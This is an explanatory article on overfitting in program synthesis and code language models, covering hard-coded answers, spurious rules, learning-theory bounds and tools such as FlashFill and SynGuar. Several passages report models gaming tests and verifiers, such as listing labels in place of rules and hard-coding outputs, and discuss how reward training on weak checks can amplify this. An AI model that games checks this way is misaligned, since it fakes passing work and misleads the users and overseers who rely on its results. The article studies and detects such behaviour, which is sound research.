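# Overfitting to visible input-output examples in program synthesis and code language models

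## What it means for a program to fit only its examples

Program synthesis is the automatic writing of programs from a description of what they should do. This description is often a handful of examples, each pairing an input with the output the user expects. A program can match every example and still produce wrong outputs for other inputs, which researchers call overfitting. The term comes from statistics, where it describes a curve that passes through all the data points but predicts new ones badly. Overfitting affects both older tools that search for a matching program and the language models that write code today.

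Suppose a user supplies a single pair, input 2 and output 4, and asks for a program. Each of these Python functions complies:

```
def double(x):
    return x + x

def square(x):
    return x * x

def lookup(x):
    if x == 2:
        return 4
```

Given 3, `double` returns 6, `square` returns 9 and `lookup` returns nothing. Whether `double` or `square` is wrong depends on which operation the user wanted, and the pair is consistent with both.

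Even with a second pair, a wrong program can still fit the examples. *Automatic Programming* (Lyu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), a survey of automated coding, uses the pairs 2 to 4 and 3 to 9 and starts from a faulty program that adds the input to itself. A good repair tool would change the addition to a multiplication, while a poor one returns an if-statement for 2 and another for 3. The survey points out that such a repair is always possible, whatever the pairs. Some general rules also fit both pairs without being correct. For example, 5x − 6 turns 2 into 4 and 3 into 9, but it gives 14 for 4, where squaring gives 16. In an unrestricted programming language, no finite list of examples rules out every wrong program.

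The visible examples are the input-output pairs or tests that a synthesiser or model is given while it writes the program. Held-out tests are inputs with known correct outputs that an evaluator keeps back and uses only to check the finished program. The intended function is the input-output behaviour the user wants on all inputs. The user may never have written it down. Lyu and colleagues remark that overfitting in synthesis can therefore go unnoticed, because nobody has recorded the correct outputs for inputs outside the visible examples.

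### Three failures with the same symptom

The function `lookup` is a hard-coded program that stores the example outputs instead of computing them. More examples make its chain of if-statements longer, but the program remains useless for any input not in the chain.

A spurious rule does compute something, and on the visible examples it happens to agree with the intended function. Take the request "remove duplicates from a list", with the visible example [1, 2, 2, 3] to [1, 2, 3], from a user who wants the remaining items in their original order:

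```
def dedup(data):
    return sorted(set(data))
```

This program passes because the example was already in ascending order. On [3, 1, 3, 2] it returns [1, 2, 3], but the user wanted [3, 1, 2]. The duplicate-removal request comes from *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), whose experiments use descriptions that leave two rules unspecified.

The third failure, the recalled solution, has its source in the training data. FizzBuzz, a stock exercise for beginners, asks for "Fizz" on multiples of 3, "Buzz" on multiples of 5, both words on multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. Suppose a user changes the 5 to a 7 and gives two examples, 3 to "Fizz" and 4 to "4". A language model might answer with the version it has met thousands of times:

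```
def label(n):
    if n % 15 == 0: return "FizzBuzz"
    if n % 3 == 0: return "Fizz"
    if n % 5 == 0: return "Buzz"
    return str(n)
```

The program passes both examples but is wrong on 5 and 7. If the user had left the exercise unchanged, the same recalled code would have been correct on every input. Recall is therefore harder to define than the other two failures, because it describes where the code came from, and recalled code may or may not fit the task.

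Some real programs mix a spurious rule with hard-coding. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, classified 333 faulty functions written by three early code models. One task asked for each corner of a polygon together with its two neighbours, and the description used a four-cornered shape as its example. Codex, OpenAI's code model at the time, wrote out four entries by position. Its code works for any quadrilateral, crashes on a triangle, and returns four entries for a pentagon, one of them wrong. Tambon and colleagues call such code "prompt-biased". Under the definitions above, it is a spurious rule with a good deal of hard-coding, because it stores the example's size but not its output.

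### Other reasons for wrong code

Plenty of code is wrong for reasons unrelated to examples. In the same collection, Codex had to write a check for whether a host name refers to the local machine. It listed the usual names but left out the machine's own host name, which is an ordinary bug. PanGu-Coder, a model from the same period, had to convert a number into a string using a given alphabet, and it returned the character at that position in the alphabet. The model had misread the description, and the prompt contained no example to overfit to. If the prompt had included a one-digit example, the same code would have passed it and looked exactly like a spurious rule. A misreading and a spurious rule have different causes, and one way to find the cause is to change or remove the examples and see whether the code changes.

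Using the tests as guidance is not a fault in itself. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025), a study of how models use visible tests, describes models that changed their output to match the exact error message the tests required. The study treats this as exploiting the tests, but a user who cares about the message's wording would say the models were following the specification. The study also uses the term "test hard coding" loosely, for fragments of test code that end up in the solution where they make no sense, rather than for a hard-coded program.

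A false positive is a wrong program that passes all the tests used to judge it. The term doesn't specify how the program came to be wrong. A program that hard-codes answers, forgets a case or misreads the description can be a false positive if there are few tests. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied false positives on MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and used an extended suite of about 105 tests per exercise to expose them. The false positives mostly read as honest attempts. In the largest persistent group, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different from one another, and a targeted scan found no signs of deliberate gaming. The number of false positives is therefore only a loose upper limit on overfitting among the programs tested.

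### Telling them apart

Every program discussed so far could pass its visible examples, so a pass carries no information about which kind it is. Other observations do.

Fresh inputs are the most direct test, but they must be inputs on which the candidate programs disagree. If the example maps 2 to 4, an input of 0 can't distinguish doubling from squaring, because both return 0. The tests must also be fair. *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks tied to particular languages and regions, runs submitted programs on unseen inputs partly to discourage hard-coding. It requires that every tested behaviour follow from the instruction, the data or common local knowledge, and that the instruction make clear that the files provided are only examples. Otherwise, a program may fail because the model had no way to infer what was expected. The tests can also be faulty. Zhang audited 2,821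 programs that had passed the small suite and failed the large one, and found that just under half were actually wrong. Many of the others had failed because of defective tests, invalid inputs or time limits.

Reading a program's code can show hard-coding directly, while testing it on new inputs gives only indirect evidence. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a rubric that scores hard-coding from 0 for a general algorithm to 100 for a literal lookup or a chain of conditions keyed to the given inputs. An honest statement that the task is impossible also scores 0. A lookup table is sometimes the right answer, however. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (Li and Ellis, 2024) shows a program that uses a dictionary to expand US state abbreviations, such as NY to New York. Such a program overfits if its dictionary contains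 only the states in the examples. People reading the same code can also disagree about how to label it. The two reviewers who labelled the 333 faulty functions for Tambon and colleagues initially agreed on 258 of them and settled the rest by discussion.

Altering the task can reveal overfitting that neither of these does. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the answers, such as "train0 is eastbound, train1 is eastbound". A checker that only compares labels accepts both the list and a real rule. The researchers then renamed all the trains and cars, kept colours and other attributes the same, and checked the same answer again. Only a real rule still gives the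 correct labels after the renaming. The method also caught an answer by GPT-5 that looked like a rule but named individual cars.

Detecting a recalled solution almost always requires changing the task. If the published exercise is unchanged, the recalled code passes every held-out test and reads like competent work. Changing the exercise, as with the 7 in FizzBuzz, shows whether the code follows the new description. One failure on a changed task is weak evidence of recall, because the model may have misread the change. Repeated failures in which the code reproduces the published version are much stronger evidence.

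### Systems that search and systems that write

Programming by example means generating a program from input-output pairs alone. In Li and Ellis's formulation, the system picks a program p from a language L such that p(x) = y for every visible pair, and succeeds if p also returns the right outputs on held-out inputs. The simplest method tries programs one at a time until one fits all the visible pairs. The best-known product, FlashFill in Microsoft Excel, works out text edits from a few filled-in cells.

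FlashFill searches only programs written in a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task. Its language has operations for cutting and joining text, common text patterns and restricted loops. Restricting the language helps prevent overfitting because a language without conditions cannot express `lookup`. Preferring short programs also helps because it penalises long chains of if-statements, although for the single pair 2 to 4 the shortest program returns 4 for every input. Neither restriction eliminates spurious rules. *SynGuar* (2021) describes a synthesiser for splitting text into words whose program overfitted after two examples and still did after nine. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (2019) treats the problem as common to search tools that propose a program, receive an input on which it fails, and try again.

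Language models usually start from a description in ordinary language, sometimes with examples to illustrate it. The description "square the number" rules out doubling, which an example mapping 2 to 4 would allow. A familiar description can also lead a model to reproduce code from its training data.

Such a model is built in stages. It first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing and code, which produces a base model. Developers then fine-tune it to imitate good answers to instructions. In the last stage, reward optimisation, the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training changes the model's parameters so that it scores higher. When an automatic checker such as a test suite supplies the score, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the major model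 families made RLVR a standard stage from DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 onwards. Earlier models may have been trained with rewards based on human ratings, which create a different incentive from rewards for passing tests. Codex and PanGu-Coder are older still, and Tambon and colleagues' account of their training includes no test-based reward. The polygon function therefore shows that a model can overfit to an example without such a reward, though one function cannot show how often this happens.

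### Selecting programs and changing the model

Tests can influence which programs a user receives without changing the model. In selection on tests, the system samples many candidate programs and keeps those that pass the visible tests. Li and Ellis do this with a model that needs tens or hundreds of attempts per problem, and they return a random program from those that pass.

Keeping only the programs that pass the visible tests can make overfitting look more common than it is in the model's raw output. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 18 are correct, 2 are wrong but pass the visible tests, and 80 fail them. The wrong programs that pass are 2 per cent of the model's output, but 10 per cent of the 20 programs the user might receive.

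Reward optimisation does change the model, but in an idealised form it gives the same result. If training maximises reward while a penalty holds the model near its starting point, the new probability of each program is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and β is the strength of the penalty. All passing programs are multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio among them stays at 2 wrong to 18 correct. As β shrinks, the failing programs disappear and the wrong programs that pass rise from 2 per cent of all output towards 10. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) takes this known result as its baseline. A rise in the number of overfitted programs after training therefore does not show that the rewards created the tendency to overfit. The relevant comparison is their share among passing programs on each task, because an average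 over all tasks shifts when training raises the pass rate on some more than on others. Actual training departs from the ideal because an update made for one task also changes the model's answers on others. In a small model trained on multiplication, Li and colleagues found that this could push the share of wrong answers either up or down.

This is why the rate of overfitting without reward optimisation matters. If a model already writes overfitted programs before any reward, rewards can at most select or amplify them, and dropping the rewards would not remove the problem. If it writes none, the rewards may be the cause. The evidence so far is mixed. Zhang found that, before reward training, small models already produced the same wrong outputs that weak tests later rewarded. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model with different checkers, and only the copy with the weaker checker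 began listing labels. *Countdown-Code* (2026) follows the same models from base to fine-tuned to reward-trained, which is the right comparison, but it counts all cheating on tests, not just hard-coding.

A measured rate of zero should be interpreted cautiously, because rare behaviour is easy to miss and rewards can amplify it. Zhang calculates that, for tasks on which only four sampled programs passed the weak tests, finding no false positives among those four is compatible with a true rate as high as 60 per cent.

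## What the mathematics says about learning a program from a few examples

Learning theory, the branch of mathematics that studies prediction from examples, explains why examples alone can never single out a program. It also shows how many examples are enough if the synthesiser is built to favour some programs over others. That number is usually in the hundreds, but users of programming by example tend to supply two or three.

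### Why a synthesiser needs a preference

Squaring fits the pairs 2 to 4 and 3 to 9, and so does x² + c(x − 2)(x − 3) for any number c, because the added term is zero at both inputs. Setting c to −1 gives the rule 5x − 6 from the previous section, and setting it to 1 gives a rule that returns 18 for input 4. Adding the pair 4 to 16 rules out every member of this family except squaring, but x² + c(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4) fits all three pairs for any c. The same method works for any finite list of numerical examples. For text, a program can handle the listed inputs with if-statements and return anything for other inputs.

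Any synthesiser that returns a single program has therefore used some preference, even if it was only the order in which it tried the candidates. No preference suits every task. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) restates the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that every learner performs the same as random guessing when averaged over all possible targets.

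A prior makes the preference explicit. It gives each program f a weight p(f) before the synthesiser sees any examples, and the weights add up to at most 1. After each example, the synthesiser sets the weight of every program that gets it wrong to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose a prior covers only four programs, with weight 0.50 on doubling, 0.30 on adding 2, 0.19 on squaring and 0.01 on 5x − 6. All four map 2 to 4, so that example removes none of them. Mapping 3 to 9 rules out doubling and adding 2, which leaves squaring with 95 per cent of the weight and 5x − 6 with 5 per cent. Squaring still has 19 times the weight of 5x − 6, as it did before the examples, because examples never change the ratio between two programs that both fit them. The choice between those two therefore depends entirely on the prior.

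A prior can come from a domain-specific language, which gives weight zero to every program it cannot express, or from a language model trained on code, as in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) and *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026). The oldest prior favors short programs. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) sets p(f) = 2^(−L), where L is the length of program f in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no complete program is also the beginning of a longer one.

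*Occam Learning Meets Synthesis Through Unification* (Ji, Xia and colleagues, 2021) measures a program's length in bits by counting the choices needed to write it down. If a language has only the four symbols x, +, 1 and 2, each choice takes two bits. The program x + 1 needs three choices, so it is 6 bits long and has a weight of 1/64.

### The Occam bound

In *Occam's razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1987) proved that a method that efficiently finds a nearly shortest hypothesis fitting its observations also learns to predict new ones. Later authors restated the result for arbitrary weights on hypotheses, and this version is more useful for programs.

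The setting is as follows. Someone draws N inputs independently and at random from the population of inputs on which the program will later run, and records the correct output for each. The error of a program f is the probability that it gives a wrong output on one more input from the same population. The theory works with an error rate because exact correctness is out of reach: no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they agree on all inputs. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every program f that is right on all N inputs satisfies

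error of f ≤ (ln(1/p(f)) + ln(1/d)) / N

where ln is the natural logarithm and d is the chance of an unluckily misleading set of examples.

The proof is short. A program with error r passes one random example with probability 1 − r, and passes all N with probability (1 − r)^N, which is at most e^(−rN). A bad program is one whose r is larger than the right-hand side of the formula, which makes e^(−rN) less than d × p(f). Each bad program therefore passes all N examples with probability at most d × p(f). Adding these probabilities over all bad programs gives at most d, because the weights p(f) sum to at most 1.

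The guarantee covers every fitting program at once, so it holds for whichever one the synthesiser picks, however it searches. But the weights must be fixed before anyone looks at the examples, as Langford stresses. Otherwise, a person could read the examples, write a lookup table for them, and claim that the table had a weight of 1 all along.

A 40-bit program has a weight p of 2^−40. If d is 0.05, then ln(1/p) + ln(1/d) = 27.7 + 3.0 = 30.7. With 1,000 random examples, the program's error is at most about 3.1 per cent. With 100 examples the limit is about 31 per cent, and with 30 or fewer it exceeds 100 per cent, so it is uninformative. A limit of 5 per cent requires 615 examples.

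Passing held-out tests is much stronger evidence than passing the same number of visible examples. Langford shows that if the program is finished before the random tests are drawn, the term for the prior disappears and the limit is ln(1/d)/N. A program that passes 100 held-out tests then has an error of at most 3 per cent, roughly the limit that the 40-bit program needed 1,000 visible examples to reach. Visible examples are weaker evidence because they are used to choose the program, and a search through many candidates gives many bad programs a chance to fit by luck. Held-out tests lose their advantage once someone uses them to choose between programs.

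### Rules against lookup tables

A hard-coded program gets longer with every example it stores. Suppose each stored pair takes 20 bits. A table of N pairs then has a weight p of 2^(−20N), so ln(1/p) is about 13.9N. Dividing by N gives a limit on the error rate of slightly more than 13.9. Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the formula gives no useful limit for the table, however many examples it stores. The same is true whenever each pair takes more than 1.44 bits.

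In *Occam's Razor*, a chapter of their textbook on learning theory, Kearns and Vazirani describe learning as finding a pattern that compresses the data. For inputs of n bits and yes-or-no answers, storing the examples takes n + 1 bits each, and they expect no predictive power from doing so. As a program's length approaches that of the examples, the guarantee of its accuracy on new inputs gradually disappears.

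Some intended functions really are tables. The dictionary of US state abbreviations mentioned earlier stops growing at 50 entries, or about 1,000 bits at the same rate. Further examples then lower the limit, but it takes around 14,000 to reach 5 per cent. The formula can greatly overestimate the number of examples a particular task needs. If all states are equally likely, for example, about 225 random draws are enough on average to show every one.

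The same calculation shows when a preference for short programs starts to favour a rule over a table. Suppose the intended function takes 60 bits to write as a rule and each stored pair again takes 20 bits.

| Visible pairs | Table | Rule | Which the prior favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 bits | 60 bits | the table, by about a million to one |
| 3 | 60 bits | 60 bits | neither |
| 4 | 80 bits | 60 bits | the rule, by about a million to one |
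| 5 | 100 bits | 60 bits | the rule, by about a trillion to one |

With two examples, a synthesiser that always returns the shortest program would return the table, which is correct by that criterion. With four, it would return the intended function, which is now shorter. The number of examples needed for this switch depends on the lengths of the outputs and the intended function. Long text outputs make the table grow faster, so fewer examples are needed, while a more complicated function requires more. A 600-bit rule doesn't become shorter than the table until the thirty-first pair.

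A preference for simplicity therefore helps little when there are only two or three examples. They contain perhaps 40 to 60 bits of data, and many useful rules are longer than that, so stating the rule takes no less space than copying out the data. The bound helps even less with so few examples. Even for a program with a weight of 1, one the user chose before seeing any examples, the formula limits the error to 5 per cent only after 60 random examples.

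More examples work against spurious rules in a different way. An example rules out a spurious rule only if the rule gives the wrong output for it. Suppose a spurious rule takes 58 bits and the intended function 60. The prior favours the spurious rule by four to one for as long as both fit, because neither gets longer when another example is added. If the two differ on 10 per cent of inputs, the spurious rule will fit three random examples with a probability of 73 per cent and nine with a probability of 39 per cent. If they differ on 1 per cent, the probability is 97 per cent for three examples and still 5 per cent for 300.

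### Short pieces do not make a short program

Finding the shortest program that fits the examples usually takes too much computation. Singhal and colleagues point out that an alphabet of 128 characters allows about 10^21 strings of ten characters, and a plain search would have to try most of them. Practical tools take shortcuts, and some of these lose the protection against overfitting that choosing the shortest program would give.

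Eusolver, a well-known tool, builds programs out of if-statements. It first collects small expressions until at least one of them gives the right output for each example, then looks for conditions that decide when to use each expression. Ji and colleagues construct a case in which the intended function is x + 1, the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the available expressions are x + 1 and the constants from 2 to n + 1. Eusolver tries the constants first because they are smaller. The constant 2 is right for input 1, the constant 3 is right for input 2, and so on, so the constants cover all the examples before the tool reaches x + 1. Eusolver then joins them with if-statements into a hard-coded program that grows with every new example, even though the tool picked the smallest available expression at each step.

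Ji and colleagues take from learning theory a general condition that is looser than requiring the shortest program. With high probability, the returned program's length must stay within some fixed power of the target program's length and grow more slowly than the number of examples. A tool that always returns the smallest program fitting the examples meets this condition, but Eusolver and a tool that returns a random fitting program do not. Their tool, PolyGen, meets it by limiting both the number and the size of expressions. On one task, finding the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list, PolyGen needed 10 examples to find the correct program and Eusolver needed 393.

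Ji and colleagues gave CVC4, which is designed to work from logical specifications, 300 random examples of a function that returns the largest of three numbers. Its program was wrong on more than 97 per cent of random inputs. PolyGen found a fully correct program after 12.2 examples on average. The comparison involves only one easy function, but it shows that 300 examples can fail to prevent overfitting when nothing in the search favours a general rule.

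### SynGuar: counting the candidates that remain

The Occam bound requires a weight for each program. In a very large language those weights are tiny, which increases the number of examples needed. *SynGuar* avoids some of this increase by using the first few examples to shrink the set of candidates before it applies the formula.

1. The user chooses the largest acceptable error, e, and the acceptable chance d that the returned program exceeds it.
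2. The synthesiser draws a random example, discards the candidates that get it wrong, and counts those that remain.
3. It repeats this step for as long as further shrinking seems worth the examples. After each count it works out an allowance of (ln(count) − ln(1/d)) / e further examples, which is zero once the count falls below 1/d. It stops when it has drawn more examples than the lowest total allowed so far.
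4. It draws a fresh batch of (ln(count) + ln(1/d)) / e random examples.
5. It returns any candidate that fits both batches, or reports that none does.

The size of the fresh batch comes from the Occam bound with equal weights. If 18 candidates remain, for example, each has a weight of 1/18. Setting the weights after seeing the first batch doesn't break the rule that they must come first, because only the fresh examples count towards N. With the stopping rule above and small enough steps, the total is at most twice what the best possible stopping rule of this kind would have used on the same examples.

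The synthesiser can count 10^42 candidates without listing them because it stores the alternatives for each part of the program separately. If five expressions produce the first part of the output and four produce the second, there are 20 combinations. Multiplying across parts and adding across alternatives gives the total, or at least an upper limit on it. An overestimate is harmless because it only makes the tool require more examples than necessary.

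In the text-splitting task, the program had to find the first four words of a string and put commas between them. The examples were random strings such as "gsa-ub hn lpa", which should become "gsa,ub,hn,lpa". Programs could extract text by position or pattern, change its case, and join pieces. The language had no if-statements, so a program could not use a lookup table, but it could still fit the examples with a spurious rule.

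| Examples seen | Candidates that still fit |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10^42 |
| 2 | about 10^20 |
| 3 | about 10^12 |
| 4 and 5 | 304,128 |
| 6 | 864 |
| 7 | 216 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 144 |
| 11 | 36 |
| 12 | 18 |

After two examples, the synthesiser returned a program that took the first two characters of the string as the first word. This worked on both examples because the text before the first separator happened to be two characters long. The rules for the other three words were wrong in similar ways, and one started three characters after the beginning of the second word. The synthesiser was still overfitting after nine examples, when 144 candidates remained. The fifth, ninth and tenth examples removed no candidates because every remaining one already got them right, so a user could not tell from those three which candidate was correct.

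The run used an e of 5 per cent and a d of 2 per cent. The number of candidates fell below 1/d, which is 50, at the eleventh example, and the tool stopped after the twelfth with 18 left. The formula then required 137 fresh examples, for a total of 149. Applying the formula straight after the first example would have required 2,018.

*SynGuar* also reports how often this produced a fully correct program, a stricter test than an error below 5 per cent. On 16 text tasks with 32 runs each, the synthesiser used about 197 examples on average and was correct in 94 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent when it was given four random examples. A second synthesiser, whose language does have if-statements, used about 357 examples and was correct in 90 per cent of runs on 59 other tasks, compared with 68 per cent with four examples. The method contributes a rule for when to stop adding examples,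 but most of the improvement presumably comes from having dozens of times as many of them.

The second synthesiser also shows how many more examples if-statements require. It looks first for a program without conditions, then for one with a single condition, and then for one with two. For one task, 213 examples were enough to justify a program without conditions. A program with one condition would have required about 1,300, and a program with two about 2,400. The number rises because allowing conditions enlarges the set of candidates, which then includes small lookup tables as well as genuine rules.

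### Convenient examples

All of these results require random examples. Langford calls independent draws the theory's only unverifiable assumption, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis note that the effect of relaxing it is often hard to assess. The strings in the SynGuar experiments came from a random generator, so the 5 per cent limit applies to strings like those, not to the names and dates in a spreadsheet.

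People who use programming by example type inputs that are short and easy to check, rather than drawing them at random. For the duplicate remover that also sorts, a thousand examples in ascending order would be no better than one. The formula's guarantee of low error would hold for ascending lists but would not cover other lists.

Well-chosen examples can also do better than random ones, as the single list [3, 1, 3, 2] did against that program. Chan and Cotterell's procedure picks an input on which the remaining candidates disagree and asks the user for the correct output. If the candidates that give the same answer to a question never hold more than half of the remaining weight, a target with a weight of 2^−40 needs at most 40 answers, compared with the 615 random examples calculated above for an error of 5 per cent. The procedure still needs a large random sample of inputs to choose from,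 but the user supplies outputs for only a few. It can also settle on the wrong program if one with more prior weight than the target matches every answer.

### What counts as simple

Program length depends on the language. Python has built-in operations for sorting a list and collecting distinct items, so the faulty duplicate remover is very short in Python. In the scheme that Ji and colleagues use, x + 1 takes 6 bits in a language with four symbols and 21 bits in one with a hundred. An interpreter for one general-purpose language can be written in any other, so the shortest programs for a function in two such languages differ in length by at most the length of an interpreter. That difference hardly matters when there are a million examples, but when there are only three examples of 20 bits each, an interpreter of several thousand bits can reverse any comparison of lengths.

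The bound also probably does not depend on simplicity. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi argues that short programs are useful here because there are few of them. As an illustration, he numbers all possible rules and keeps only those whose number is m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. Most of these rules are enormously long. With 1,000 examples there are only 168 of them, so each can have a weight of 1/168. If one of them fitted all 1,000 examples, the formula would limit its error to 0.8 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for the 40-bit program.

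Such a strange collection would almost certainly contain no rule that fits. Keinath-Esmail and Louis defend the preference for short programs on this practical ground. A learner who knows nothing about the target can start with the shortest programs and allow longer ones until something fits, without guessing in advance which small collection contains the answer. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree that this doesn't make simple programs more likely to be correct. The preference helps a synthesiser when the functions people want can be written as short programs in its language, which is why designers of domain-specific languages provide operations for the tasks they expect.

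### A limit on error is not a forecast

A program can be perfect even when the limit on its error is above 100 per cent. Langford constructs artificial problems on which the Occam bound is almost exact, so nobody can tighten it much in general without extra information about the task. On ordinary tasks, the error may be far below the bound. With four random examples and SynGuar's settings, the formula limits the error to 98 per cent for a program with a weight of 1 and gives no useful limit for any realistic program. The two synthesisers nevertheless returned fully correct programs in 34 and 68 per cent of their runs. Finding those rates required running the tools, and the rates would have been different with another language, set of tasks or way of choosing examples.

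## Experiments with synthesis tools that search for a matching program

Older synthesis tools search for a program that fits the examples. They contain no language model and were not trained with a reward for passing tests, so when they overfit, the cause is the language of the candidate programs, the order of the search, or the examples. Researchers can vary each of these and count the wrong programs that result.

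### How FlashFill stores and ranks programs

FlashFill grew out of help forums for Excel, where users explain what they want by posting a few examples. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, describes a forum user who wanted to pull codes such as 865-000-0000 out of longer lines of text. An expert first suggested taking the 12 characters after the first closing bracket, which fitted the posted examples but failed on a line without a bracket. The next suggestion, to take the three characters before the first hyphen and the eight after it, failed on a line containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third program, which looked for three characters, a hyphen, three more, another hyphen and four more, worked on the whole sheet. The first two programs were spurious rules that a person wrote from the same kind of evidence that FlashFill receives.

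A FlashFill program joins pieces of text, each of which is fixed text, a stretch copied from the input, or a loop that repeats such pieces. The program finds each end of a copied stretch by counting characters or by looking for a pattern, for example the start of the second number. Patterns are made from a short list of building blocks, such as digits, capital letters, spaces and individual punctuation marks. A program can begin with conditions that choose between different ways of joining pieces, but a condition can only test how often a pattern occurs in the input.

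For most examples, even this small language contains a huge number of matching programs. Singh and Gulwani (2015), in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, looked for a correct one among them. In one of their cases, an Excel user wanted to put "Mr." before each name in a column and typed "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". FlashFill found more than ten million programs that do this. Some of them copy the "r" in "Mr." from the end of the name, and would turn the next name, "Simon", into "Mn. Simon".

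FlashFill stores all these programs without listing them individually. The output 425-706-7709 has 12 characters, so there are 2,048 ways to cut it into consecutive pieces, but each piece must be one of only 78 stretches of the output. The tool works out every way of producing each stretch and links the results into a network, in which each route from the first character to the last is one program. For a second example, it builds a second network and keeps only the programs that appear in both.

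If no single program fits two examples, FlashFill puts them into separate groups, finds a program for each group, and looks for conditions that tell the groups apart. Gulwani points out that giving every example its own group would always fit the examples but would not generalise at all. The result would be close to a lookup table. FlashFill therefore keeps merging groups as long as one program works for both.

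FlashFill's narrow choice of conditions also blocks some hard-coding. One user turned Otis Daniels into "Otis, D." and Mary Leslie into "Mary, L.", but typed "Kimberley, J." for Kimberly Jones. A synthesiser that writes Python could fit the typo with an if-statement for that one name. FlashFill found no condition that separated Kimberly from the other two, so it flagged the cell as a probable mistake and suggested "Kimberly, J." instead. Language models can write any condition, and Khan, Gulwani and colleagues (2025) worded their prompt in *LLM-Guided Compositional Program Synthesis* to discourage conditions that fit only the given values.

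### When the ranking picks the wrong program

A ranking determines which of the remaining programs the user gets. Gulwani wrote the first ranking by hand. It puts programs with fewer pieces before programs with more, copied text before fixed text, patterns before character counts, and broad patterns such as "letters" before narrow ones such as "capital letters". This ranking is a prior in the sense of the previous section, although it orders programs without giving them numerical weights.

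Simple preferences of this kind conflict. In "Mr. Roger", the single letter r in "Mr." should be fixed text. But when another user typed "M.Sipser" next to "Mark Sipser", the single letter M should come from the input, because otherwise every name in the column would begin with M.

Gulwani and Jain (2019), in *Programming by Examples*, illustrate the problem with a column of references from which the user wants the year:

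| Input | Intended output | "First number" | "Last number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing page numbers, 1993 | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 |
| 64-67, 1995 | 1995 | 64 | 1995 |

If the user gives only the first row as an example, both programs fit it and are equally simple in structure. If the tool happens to rank "first number" higher, it fills the second row with 64. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples* (Gulwani, Harris and Singh, 2012) describes how users repair such errors by correcting the cell, after which the tool runs again with the correction as another example. Here, changing 64 to 1995 rules out "first number".

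The repair happens only if someone notices the 64. Gulwani and Jain also discuss a method that needs no correction. The tool runs both programs on the remaining rows and picks the one whose outputs are more alike, so it would choose a program that returns a column of four-digit years over one that returns a mixture of years and page numbers.

The ranking heavily affects how often the top-ranked program is wrong. Gulwani and Jain compared five rankings on 640 tasks from Microsoft's customers. They counted a program as correct if it gave the right output for all the other inputs in the task.

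| Ranking | Correct after one example | Correct after two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22% | 60% |
| Shortest program | 37% | 69% |
| Fewest constants | 38% | 60% |
| Shortest program and fewest constants | 44% | 72% |
| Learned from about 100 other tasks | 65% | 81% |

Every ranking used the same examples and language, so the differences within each column come from the preference. Even the best ranking failed on 35 per cent of tasks after one example and on 19 per cent after two. After one example, its top ten included a correct program for 79 per cent of tasks, so in 14 per cent the tool had found one but did not rank it first. The other 21 per cent may include tasks that the language could not express.

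Every candidate program already fit the visible example. The learned ranking was trained to place programs that also worked on the task's other inputs above those that did not, so this training worked against overfitting.

An earlier ranking of the same kind, by Singh and Gulwani, relied on clues that a person might also use. One user wanted to extract the city from addresses such as "243 Flyer Dr,Cambridge, MA 02145". A program that takes the third run of letters returns "Cambridge" here, but returns "Los" for an address in Los Angeles. A program that takes the text between the first two commas works for both. One clue in favour of the second program is that it uses a comma to mark both the start and the end of the text it extracts.

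Singh and Gulwani found that, on more than 175 tasks, the hand-written ranking needed an average of 4.17 examples to reach the right program, while the learned one needed 1.48. Both are far fewer than the hundreds SynGuar requires for its guarantee, but FlashFill offers no guarantee, and its ranking was built for the kinds of task that spreadsheet users have.

Because FlashFill keeps all the matching programs, it can run them on the remaining rows and highlight the cells where they disagree. This check doesn't require knowing the correct outputs, and it saves the user from reading the whole column. It misses an error if all the matching programs agree on the same wrong output, which may happen when FlashFill's language can't express the intended function.

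Sometimes a spurious rule is right on every row the user has. A colleague of Gulwani's wanted to copy the number of page hits for links that contained the folder name "pictures" and enter 0 for all others. FlashFill had no pattern for the word "pictures", but it filled in the column correctly by counting slashes. This worked because every picture link in the sheet had six slashes and no other link did. A link to a paper stored one folder deeper would have broken the rule. Gulwani argues that a spreadsheet tool only needs a program that gives the right outputs on the rows in the sheet. By that standard the slash-counting program succeeded, although it would be a poor program to reuse on new links.

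### Counterexample-guided synthesis

FlashFill depends on a user to notice wrong outputs. If someone has written a complete logical specification, software can do the checking. Counterexample-guided synthesis is a loop between a learner, which proposes programs, and a checker:

1. The learner finds a program that fits all the examples collected so far. At the start there are none.
2. The checker tries to prove that this program meets the specification on every input.
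3. If the proof succeeds, the loop ends. If the program is wrong, the checker returns an input on which it fails, together with a correct output.
4. The learner adds this counterexample to its examples and searches again.

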